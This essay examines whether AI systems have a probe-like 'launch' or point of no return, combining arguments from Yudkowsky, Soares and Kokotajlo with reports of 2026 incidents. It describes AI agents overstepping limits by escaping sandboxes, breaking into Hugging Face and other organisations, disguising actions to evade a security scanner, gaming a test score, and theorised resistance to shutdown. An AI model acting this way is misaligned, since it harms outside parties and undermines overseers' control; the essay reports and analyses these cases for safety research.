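# Does AI have a launch moment? Locating the point of no return for AI systems against a space-probe launch

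## The probe launch and what the comparison claims

Some writers on AI risk compare building an AI smarter than humans to launching a space probe. The comparison comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how to keep such an AI from doing harm), and Nate Soares, its president. Once a probe has launched, its builders can't physically reach it to repair it, so a serious fault may be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the builders of a superhuman AI will be in much the same position, except that a serious fault could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

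A common reply to the probe comparison is that AI companies release one model after another, see what goes wrong and correct it in the next. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) thinks this step-by-step approach could keep working unless AI's abilities jump sharply at some threshold. The comparison itself is also disputed. A probe launches at a known time, but AI has no such clear moment, and people who use the comparison have placed the equivalent of launch at different points over the years.

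### What a launch changes

In July 2023 NASA sent commands to Voyager 2, a probe then 46 years old, that unexpectedly turned it by a couple of degrees. The probe was nearly 20 billion kilometres away, and the turn was enough to interrupt contact. Its main antenna has a beam 2.3 degrees wide in one radio band and only half a degree wide in the other, according to Hackaday's *Voyager Command Glitch Causes Unplanned Pause in Communications* (2023), and only one station on Earth, at Canberra, can communicate with it. NASA restored contact by early August, but had to do so remotely, whereas a mechanic could turn a car's antenna by hand.

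Launch is the event after which a probe's builders can no longer physically reach it. They can still send it new software, but as Soares told an audience at Google, in a talk that the Future of Life Institute posted in April 2017, a patch gets through only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that applies the patch all work. If one of those fails, the builders can't repair it. NASA lost the Viking 1 lander on Mars in 1982 after an update broke the lander's antenna pointing. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, likens the radio link to the wings of an airplane. Wings hold up the airplane's weight without removing it, and the link likewise lets builders correct some faults while the probe remains out of reach.

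Launch also puts the probe into real conditions for the first time. Engineers can spin it in a centrifuge and run it in a vacuum chamber, but they can't test it beforehand in eleven months of weightless flight, during which a slow fuel leak probably destroyed the Mars Observer probe in 1993. Launch puts the whole mission at risk at once. Yudkowsky calls this "ruin", after "gambler's ruin", the mathematicians' term for what happens to a bettor who stakes everything until nothing is left. A lost probe may end a mission and somebody's career, but NASA and everyone else carry on.

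He calls these troubles Murphy's Curses of Inaccessibility, Novelty and Ruin. A launch also has a feature that helps the engineers, and he has no curse for it. They choose the date, so they can finish every review and rehearsal beforehand, and they can stop the countdown if somebody is uneasy about a valve that morning.

People at MIRI were impressed by how NASA uses that time. According to Soares, NASA has three separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the probe runs all three and follows the majority when they disagree. An undated wiki page, *AI safety mindset*, describes a hypothetical bug that would crash a probe only if seven planets lined up. By NASA's standard, the engineers would fix it anyway because code that can crash at all is badly designed, whereas the maker of a word processor could reasonably wait until a customer complained.

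At a probe launch, the builders lose access to the craft, it meets real conditions, and the whole stake is committed, all on a date the builders chose. Other cases have only some of these features. A word processor meets its first real users on its release date, but its maker can send out a corrected version the next week. In Yudkowsky's own example of France in 1940, the French had never faced an attack like the German one through the Ardennes forest, and they had the whole country to lose. But they still had access to their forts, and Germany chose the date.

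We can therefore ask four questions about any event proposed as AI's launch. Does it end people's access to the system? Is it the system's first exposure to the conditions that matter? Does it commit everything at stake? Do the builders know and choose the date? An event can be important even if the answer is yes to only one or two of these, but then the habits of probe engineers may not carry over to AI. For example, a final review before launch is of little use to builders who don't know when the launch will happen.

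### What AI developers build, and how they change it

These systems are mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure. During training, which takes months, an algorithm works through trillions of words and adjusts the numbers. The final numbers are the model's weights. Kraus explains that an engineer can read ordinary software line by line, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model.

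Customers often never see that file because the model is hosted, meaning the company runs it on computers it controls and people send it requests over the internet. The company can update the system by training the weights further, swapping in another model, or putting a new filter around the old one, and the next request goes to the changed system.

Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In this literature, having a goal does not imply having feelings. One can say that a chess program that guards its queen and lays traps is trying to win without supposing that it feels anything. In his Google talk, Soares used evolution as a warning. Natural selection favours genes that spread, yet it produced humans who use birth control and who care about things that used to go along with survival and reproduction, such as good food and esteem. He expected training, by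 default, to similarly produce goals that fit the makers' intentions in the training environment but depart from them once the system has many more options. He added that a system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on. That gives a capable misaligned system a reason to resist attempts to change it or turn it off.

A probe is out of reach because it is far away, and a broken antenna doesn't resist repair. An AI's weights may sit in a building that its developers can drive to, so if the system is ever out of reach, the cause will have to be something other than distance. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, it is mainly the system's own resistance. The probe comparison includes no intelligent opponent, which is probably why Yudkowsky has usually paired it with computer security, where such an opponent looks for security holes.

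### How the comparison developed

Yudkowsky drew the comparison in *AI Alignment* (2016), the slides for a talk he gave at Stanford that May. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to have the goals that people intend, and he used three comparisons to show why it is hard. As with rockets, huge stresses break things that hold up in normal engineering. As with space probes, the system may be "high and out of reach" when something goes wrong. Roughly as in cryptography, an intelligent search may find paths the designers hadn't considered. He advised treating the problem like a "cryptographic rocket probe".

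He didn't say which event puts an AI out of reach, but a fable in the same slides gives some idea. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. When it starts giving people heroin, they add a penalty for drugs, and fixes like this work for a while. Later the AI works out that the programmers would dislike its next plan, so it keeps its outward behaviour reassuring. Then it either crosses some threshold in improving its own code or gets 100,000 more processors because Google has bought the company. It becomes much smarter and starts on nanotechnology. The programmers had plenty of access early in the story, and nobody in it would have called the day the AI got the processors a launch.

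Speaking to programmers in 2017, Soares used their term, "deployment", for the launch moment. He said parts of a smarter-than-human system have to work perfectly "on the first real deployment", because once the system is out there, people can improve it only through code that already works. In this version of the comparison, the AI equivalent of a probe launch looks like the system's release.

This literature also uses rockets to illustrate a different problem, ignorance of the theory. In Yudkowsky's 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, the characters want to hit the Moon before anyone has the physics to aim at it. The two uses are easy to confuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2* (2023) followed a failed SpaceX launch, and a commenter there complained that the argument conflated "no opportunity to experiment" with having no second try after a failure. The distinction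 is a good one, and such rocket tests illustrate it. The rocket was beyond repair once it left the pad, it was in real conditions, and the company had picked the day. But SpaceX did not depend entirely on that flight, and it went on to build and fly other rockets.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the comparison its widest audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", covers what makes an engineering problem hard and how people should behave when they face one, according to the *Resources for Chapter 10* on the book's website. The probe appears there alongside nuclear reactors and computer security. In Kraus's summary, defects in a probe often show only after launch, a reactor can go out of control faster than its operators respond, and security has to hold against an adversary who tries every odd case. The moment compared to the launch has changed since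 2017. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares divide time into a Before, when AI could not kill everyone if it tried, and an After, when it could. The crossing from Before to After need not happen on the day a system is released.

On the same page they grant that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try, if they have robust tools and strong theories. Yudkowsky himself estimated in 2026 that aerospace engineers' methods get probes to work more often than not. So the comparison alone isn't enough to support the book's conclusion. A single try is more frightening the less the builders understand what they are building, and much of the pessimism comes from the further claim that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood fuel and valves.

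Kraus doubts that such comparisons settle much for a technology with no clear precedent. When Yudkowsky and Soares list the ways in which superintelligence (AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task) would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, he replies that this is another analogy, and that it can also support the opposite conclusion. He wrote in December 2025 that nuclear weapons came from a line of lethal explosives, while AI has so far come mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison, but it leaves open whether access to an AI can end.

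Yudkowsky's May 2026 post, *Irretrievability*, is largely a complaint that people in AI safety keep misunderstanding him. He suggests "the Irretrievability Problem" as a name they might find harder to twist than "one-shot". He calls a project one-shot if a severe enough failure leaves nobody able to try again. The term applies to the project as a whole, so a shoe company can be one-shot even though its founders get many tries at making a good shoe. He also denies two claims that he says others attribute to him: that a superintelligence would win in an instant, and that people must work everything out from theory and learn nothing from weaker AIs. One commenter replied that the opponents he has in mind mostly accept that there is a first try that counts, and that they really disagree with him about how much earlier experiments carry over to it.

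This definition does not require a launch. France could lose the war only once in 1940, but it had no launch day, and a start-up can run out of money on a date that nobody planned. AI could also be one-shot without any event resembling a probe launch. Conversely, AI companies might take an irreversible step without staking everyone's future on it.

Several events could count as AI's launch, if it has one. The earliest is training, which creates the weights. Later candidates are internal use, when a company runs a new model for its own work before or without releasing it, and public release, when outsiders can use it. The launch could also come when the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, when thieves take them, or when the AI copies them to computers its developer does not control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. In their later writings, Yudkowsky and Soares point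 to the time when one AI, or several together, becomes able to take over, regardless of what anyone has released by then. There may also be no single launch event, and people may instead hand decisions over to AI systems gradually until they can't take them back.

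## What "point of no return" means

Some of these events are easy to date, since a company knows the day it publishes a file. A gradual handover to AI has no such day, but at some time during it people would lose their chance to change course. Writers on AI risk call that time the point of no return. The other events should also be judged by whether people lose that chance, because an event can be impossible to undo and still leave people able to prevent a disaster.

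### The day it becomes too late

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) defines the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had career advice in mind. People who want to reduce the risk often ask how many years they have, and a plan that takes twelve years to produce results is a bad one if they have ten. One reader of the post concluded that most graduate degrees taken for the credential were poor bets.

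Kokotajlo thought that counting the years until AI takes over, meaning that an AI or a group of AIs rules the world and orders humans about, overestimates how much time people have. He sketched three situations in which it is already too late even though no AI rules anything yet. In one, a misaligned AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but rivals are about to build and release their own. He expected that the point of no return could come years before the milestones forecasters usually watch, such as the world economy doubling in four years. He later added that nuclear war or a pandemic could also end a group's chances, so people choosing a career should also consider when those might happen.

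He also quoted a similar remark by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. Ord said we should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than when the event happens. His example was climate change, whose effects come so late that people could pass the point of no return before most of the damage occurs.

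Ord's own estimate for AI follows this way of counting. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave a 50% chance that humans create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that they stay in charge of their future if they do. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives 10%, which he described as the chance of losing control of the future in a bad way. That figure includes outcomes in which humans lose control but survive.

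### The ball and the net

One commenter on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk researchers write, agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens. But the commenter objected that Kokotajlo had mistaken a feature of his model of the world for a feature of the world itself. On this view, a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, meaning the actions someone could take to change the outcome.

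The commenter's example is a 1 kg ball that falls with an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. When does it become too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground? The question has no answer until we know what we can stop it with. Suppose we have a net that breaks if the ball is moving too fast. The comment gives the net's limit as a force, but gravity pulls on the ball with the same force all the way down. What grows is the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed. After t seconds the speed is 9.8t metres per second, so the momentum of a 1 kg ball is 9.8t kg·m/s. A net that can hold a momentum of X fails once 9.8t is greater than X, which happens at

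t = X/9.8 seconds.

The point of no return comes after 0.5 seconds if X is 4.9 and after 2 seconds if X is 19.6, even though the ball and the fall are the same. So nobody can use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because it depends on the net's strength.

Two more details matter later for AI. If the ball falls from 10 metres, it lands after about 1.4 seconds with a momentum of 14. The stronger net can hold that, so with that net it is not too late until the ball touches the ground. The second detail is that a slow response makes the point of no return come earlier. If the owner of the weaker net needs 0.3 seconds to swing it into place, they have to start moving within 0.2 seconds of the drop, even though the net would still hold the ball at 0.4.

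Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with all of this and that his post had already made the date relative to a "we", a group or even a single person whose influence over the future could shrink drastically. A third participant supported him by citing the post's opening definition, which names the group. I think the definition still works on this point despite the ball and the net, as long as whoever uses it also says what the group can do.

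The commenter's second objection is harder to answer. Influence over something as complicated as AI probably doesn't vanish at any one identifiable time. If it did, that would be surprising and would need an explanation. The loss also began long ago. People lost some of their chance when OpenAI started, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A pessimist about alignment who expects powerful AI soon should think that most of the loss has already happened.

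Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, the point of no return is when most of the little they have left is gone. This baseline keeps the date from being pushed back to the Greeks, but it doesn't show that the remaining influence will end on any particular day. He had acknowledged in the post that it might disappear over several years, and in the thread he offered to label the single date a toy model.

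### Putting the definition into symbols

The argument becomes easier to settle with a quantity that changes over time. Choose a group, and an outcome it wants to avoid. Let V(t) be the best chance of a good outcome that the group can still secure if it starts doing its best at time t:

V(t) = the maximum, over every plan π open to the group at t, of P(good outcome | the situation at t, and the group follows π)

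The point of no return for that group is the time when V(t) falls below a chosen level c. Kokotajlo's word "significantly" doesn't specify c, so anyone who uses the term has to choose a value.

A plan is "open to the group" only if the group knows enough to carry it out. Somebody in the thread remarked that, in an extreme sense of "could", there is basically no point of no return, since we always could sit down at a computer and type in the code of a perfectly safe AI. That plan isn't open to anyone, because nobody knows the code. The group could spend five years looking for it, though, and V(t) includes whatever chance that plan has of working.

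For the ball, with a net already in position, V is 1 until X/9.8 seconds and 0 afterwards, so every level between 0 and 1 gives the same date. For AI, the date may depend on the level. For example, two groups might keep putting off their work. The first group's V stays at 0.8 until it drops to 0.1 in year 6. The second group's V falls steadily, with V = 0.8 − 0.08t after t years, so it has no chance left after ten years. The table shows when each group passes the point of no return at three possible levels.

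| Chosen level | V stays at 0.8, then drops to 0.1 in year 6 | V = 0.8 − 0.08t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | year 6 | 1.25 years |
| 0.5 | year 6 | 3.75 years |
| 0.2 | year 6 | 7.5 years |

Someone who would give up at 0.5 and someone who would give up only at 0.2 agree on the date on the first curve, but are 3.75 years apart on the second. No observation of the AI systems could show that either is wrong, because they differ only about what counts as too little hope. A group on the first curve can use all the time before year 6 to prepare, provided it knows about year 6. A group on the second loses the same amount for each year it waits, so it should start now rather than spend time looking for the exact date.

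AI has a launch-like moment only if V drops sharply, as on the first curve. How sharp the drop must be depends on how quickly the group can respond, as with the owner of the slow net. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 over three months counts as sharp for a parliament that needs two years to pass a law, but a company that can change its system in a week may get a dozen chances to intervene during that time.

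The commenter was right that a sudden loss of the ability to make corrections needs an explanation. For a space probe, the explanation is that within minutes of launch the rocket has carried it out of reach of hands-on repair. For AI, the usual explanation is that the system itself resists correction, once it can defeat whatever people try and a failure would rule out another attempt.

Even for a probe, though, the launch and the point of no return can be years apart. Viking 1's launch ruled out repairs by hand, but V stayed high until controllers sent the 1982 update that cut off contact, when the probe was already working on Mars. If AI has something like a launch, it may likewise remove some means of correction and leave V high for a while, with far fewer ways to recover from a mistake.

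### Can a group come back?

Readers of Kokotajlo's post disagreed about whether people's ability to influence the outcome normally shrinks or grows over time. One wrote that people can steer a little away from catastrophe today and will be less able to tomorrow. Another replied that people are blind today and will know more and be able to do more tomorrow.

Both effects are real, but V already includes the second, because the best plan may be to study the problem first and act later. If the estimated chances are correct, the group can't expect V to rise. V rises only when the news is better than expected, for example if alignment turns out to be easier than people thought.

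This also limits a group's chance of recovering. If V has fallen to 0.1, the chance of it ever getting back to 0.5 is at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%. A 40% chance, for example, would already give the group at least a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of a good outcome, which contradicts the 0.1. "No return" in this sense means that a return is unlikely, and it is less likely the further V has fallen. Requiring return to be strictly impossible would put the date much later, perhaps at extinction itself, which would make it useless for planning.

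V differs in one respect from Kokotajlo's definition, which is about influence. Influence is the gap between V and the chance of a good outcome if the group does nothing. A small charity whose work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 0.70 to 0.72 loses all its influence if it goes bankrupt, but the outlook for everybody hardly changes. Influence can also end because things go well. If somebody solved alignment tomorrow, people who work on AI risk would have little risk left to reduce, and nobody would want to call that a point of no return. Influence is the better measure for careers, but V suits the probe comparison better because that comparison is about whether a good outcome is still within reach.

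### Steps, harms and the date people notice

People often assume that four events happen at the same time: an irreversible step, an irreversible harm, the loss of the means to correct course, and the moment when somebody notices. An asteroid like the one in the film *Armageddon* helps to separate them. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years, and a rocket can push it aside only if it launches at least two years before impact. The government has one rocket and could build another in a year.

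The harm comes on the day of the impact, but the government loses the ability to prevent it before then. If the rocket is still in its hangar, the government has until two years before the impact to launch it. If the government has scrapped the rocket, it has to start building a new one at least three years before the impact. Scrapping the rocket five years before the impact is therefore foolish, but there is still time to replace it. If a new rocket took four years to build, the same decision would be the point of no return, because the new rocket would be ready a year too late.

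Astronomers may notice the asteroid before or after the point of no return. If they first spot it a year before impact, that point passed when nobody was worried about it. Some outcomes never had a point of no return. According to Wiblin and colleagues, no deflection method proposed so far would work on an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction. V would have been low from the beginning for an asteroid like that, so there was no date on which anybody lost the chance to deflect it.

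Irreversibility matters because it closes off choices, and it comes in degrees. *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* gives the example of a white cloth, which is easy to dye black but much harder to make white again. Option value is the benefit of keeping such choices open when the future is uncertain. Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than dyeing a cloth, because no one can recall the copies that strangers have already downloaded. But if the model is too weak to do serious damage, publishing it hardly changes V, so the company has taken an irreversible step without passing a point of no return.

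Harm can also be irreversible when the developer is still able to correct the system. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the death can't be undone, but the maker can still take every car off the road the same day. Writers who use the probe comparison worry more about the reverse case, in which a developer loses the ability to shut down a system that has so far behaved well. There would be no victim or accident report to show when that happened.

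People could also notice the loss long after it happens, or may not notice it at all. A critic of Kokotajlo on LessWrong contrasted a takeover, a physical event that a later historian could date exactly, with a point of no return, whose date depends on assumptions about what people could have done instead. Two historians with perfect records could still disagree about that date if they made different assumptions.

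### Different dates for different groups

rosehadshar (2023) pointed out in *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* that how easily people can influence a decision depends on who they are. They have access to different resources, and some are many more steps removed from the US President than others. The date on which their influence runs out should also vary from person to person.

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a model that could be dangerous, and the outcome to avoid is a takeover by any AI, whoever built it. In year 1 the company can do a lot to prevent this by deleting its model and telling nobody how it worked. In year 2 a rival in the same country catches up, and deleting the model no longer achieves much. The company has passed its point of no return, but the government can still regulate both firms. In year 5 a laboratory abroad catches up too, so the government can't prevent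 the outcome by itself either. All states together could still agree to close the large computing centres that such models need, until perhaps year 9, when the models can run on computers that anyone can buy. The same development therefore has three points of no return, one each for the company, the government and all states together, spread over seven years.

If a group can do everything a smaller group can do and knows everything it knows, its V is never lower than the smaller group's, so at the same level its point of no return can't come earlier. Both conditions matter, because a government may have far more power than a company and still know nothing about a model that the company runs only in its own building. If the outcome to avoid is that model escaping, the company may be able to prevent it while the government never had much of a chance.

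"All states together" is also an odd group, because nobody can give it orders. If V for all states means the chance they would have if they cooperated perfectly, it could stay high while every actual government was helpless. A more useful V for the group includes the chance that its members agree in time. Because negotiations take years, the group's point of no return comes earlier, as it does for any slow actor.

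It is also unclear whether people have lost their means to act if they could act but are unwilling to. Campaigners act by persuading officials, so their V falls if politics turns against them so thoroughly that no official will listen, as happens in two of Kokotajlo's sketches. The officials' V may not have changed, because they could still order the computing centres to close tomorrow. A campaigner and a minister could therefore put the point of no return years apart and both be right about their own situation. The minister's later date doesn't help the campaigner decide what to do this year, and it is little comfort to anyone else if no minister will ever give the order.

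For a probe, the group is its builders, since only they have any prospect of repairing it. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a much larger group. When they warn that a failure could leave nobody able to try again, "nobody" covers every company and every government, so the date that matters for their claim is the last one, when V falls for all of them together. Even after a company can no longer recall its own model, a state with working police and access to the computers may still be able to act.

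## Training, internal use and public release as the launch

OpenAI treats training a model, using it internally and releasing it to the public as separate stages. Under the rules in its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research, which includes testing, to internal use, and another before public release. A model's "launch" usually means its public release, but a company gives up less control at that point than the word suggests.

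### What each step commits

Training uses money and computing time and produces a file. As long as nobody else has that file, the company can delete it or go back to a copy saved earlier in the run. But a model can affect other computers before its training is finished. In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often by running code or searching the web, and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the model breaks into another computer during this stage, deleting the model will not undo the break-in.

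During internal use, the model does real work. OpenAI's employees can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. The company can end that access at any time, but it may then have to check the code the model has already written for mistakes.

Public release opens the model to many people the company doesn't know. The company can't take back answers the model has already given, so someone who has used it to find a hole in a bank's software keeps that knowledge after losing access. But the company can still change, restrict or withdraw a hosted model.

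### Release in stages

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that paying ChatGPT users and programmers who build on its models would get it over the following days. Their version refuses advanced requests about breaking into computers. Only a small group of testers would have the model's full abilities in that area, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and OpenAI planned to widen access later.

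The release had several dates, different people got different versions, and OpenAI could reverse any part of it. A space probe launch differs because engineers can't send up part of the probe first to see how it goes.

OpenAI once expected something more like a launch. It writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities) as a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. It held that view when it delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. For a model too risky to release widely, it suggests giving access only to trusted users, or releasing the model's outputs but not the model itself. It can also keep a model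 unreleased, as it decided to do with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra.

Release exposes a model to people who will try things the testers never thought of, but OpenAI had been worried about Astra for almost four weeks by then. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August the company paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, because Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's policy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as an ability that could create unprecedented new ways of causing severe harm. A model at the lower level, High, needs safeguards before the company deploys it. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, a Critical model also needs them during development,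 whatever the release plans. Under these rules, a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

### A model that had only internal users

That assumption had some support by July 2026, when OpenAI described its experience with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and staff had begun to use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

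In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that kept it off the internet, then posted its method. In another case it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get around the scanner. OpenAI mostly checked one action at a time, but steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something no one would approve.

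OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed these failures. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the missed cases was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

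The company couldn't take back the GitHub post. Staff closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. This step was irreversible, but it hardly mattered, because a faster way to train a tiny language model doesn't endanger anyone.

In this case the model was first exposed to the conditions that matter during internal use, not at release. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can reveal everything a model will do, so deployment should begin with a few monitored users. That is sensible for a model whose failures are small enough to observe and correct.

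### Break-ins during testing

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators worked out that its agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them without the full safeguards that its customers' versions have. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a research model the company never intended to release carried out most of the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI had set the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they got around both restrictions, and those stuck on the unsolved tasks began looking for help on other companies' computers.

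Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

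Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, more than a week after the intrusion began. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a group of its research computers. The company stopped the tests, quarantined the research model's weights and said publicly on 21 July that the agents were its own.

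Signs had appeared as early as May, when agents first left messages for one another during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed some of these messages and found that the agents had internet access they shouldn't have had. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

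The agents were trying to get a good test result. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that most already had the answers they needed, but they had reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they got them. It didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents that came across the others' messages declined to take part.

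Engineers handle a probe most carefully while it is on the ground, but OpenAI guarded these models less closely in testing than the ones it sells. When it later reran the test with the setup its customers use, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

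Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that it used only internally, had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that software Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 systems. Two companies had let models under test attack outsiders, and a safety review just before release would not have prevented either case.

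### Asking for the argument before the training run

These incidents led OpenAI to apply some of its precautions earlier, during training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models does.

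Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The word "deploy" usually suggests a finished product, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended safety cases to development, which includes training.

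On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that companies shouldn't scale up further than their confidence in safety allows. He wants to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into mandatory safety thresholds for continued development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also wants researchers to build safety cases step by step for more capable models.

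Two weeks later one of OpenAI's safety cases failed. The company had argued that a model in training couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the restriction and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Staff weren't sure whether it should have, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused its other work with its most capable models.

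On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in which it called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. By November it had gone further and required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

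If a company needs an approved safety case before a training run can start, the start of the run looks like a launch. But the safety case concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so the people approving it can't inspect the model as they could a probe. The case from September relied mainly on containment around the model, which engineers can test in advance. An argument about the model's own goals would have to wait until there was a model to examine, and it could go out of date as the run continued. For training, then, a company needs repeated checks more than a single approval before the start.

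The rules for internal use are patchier than those for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI act and the EU AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models that it uses internally, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. The September guidelines cover neither internal use nor release. For Astra, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use, and its November post describes safeguards for training, internal use and release. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them.

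### What people could still do afterwards

None of these failures was a point of no return. Hugging Face contained the break-in, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. The September incident did less damage, and OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If V is the best chance people still have of avoiding an AI takeover, an agent asking a chatbot about France probably did little to lower it.

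OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot". During the pause, it had its own agents attack its research systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, and the company now trains its most capable models without internet access. The Tribune reports that OpenAI found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

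In October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the two famous incidents were not the only ones.

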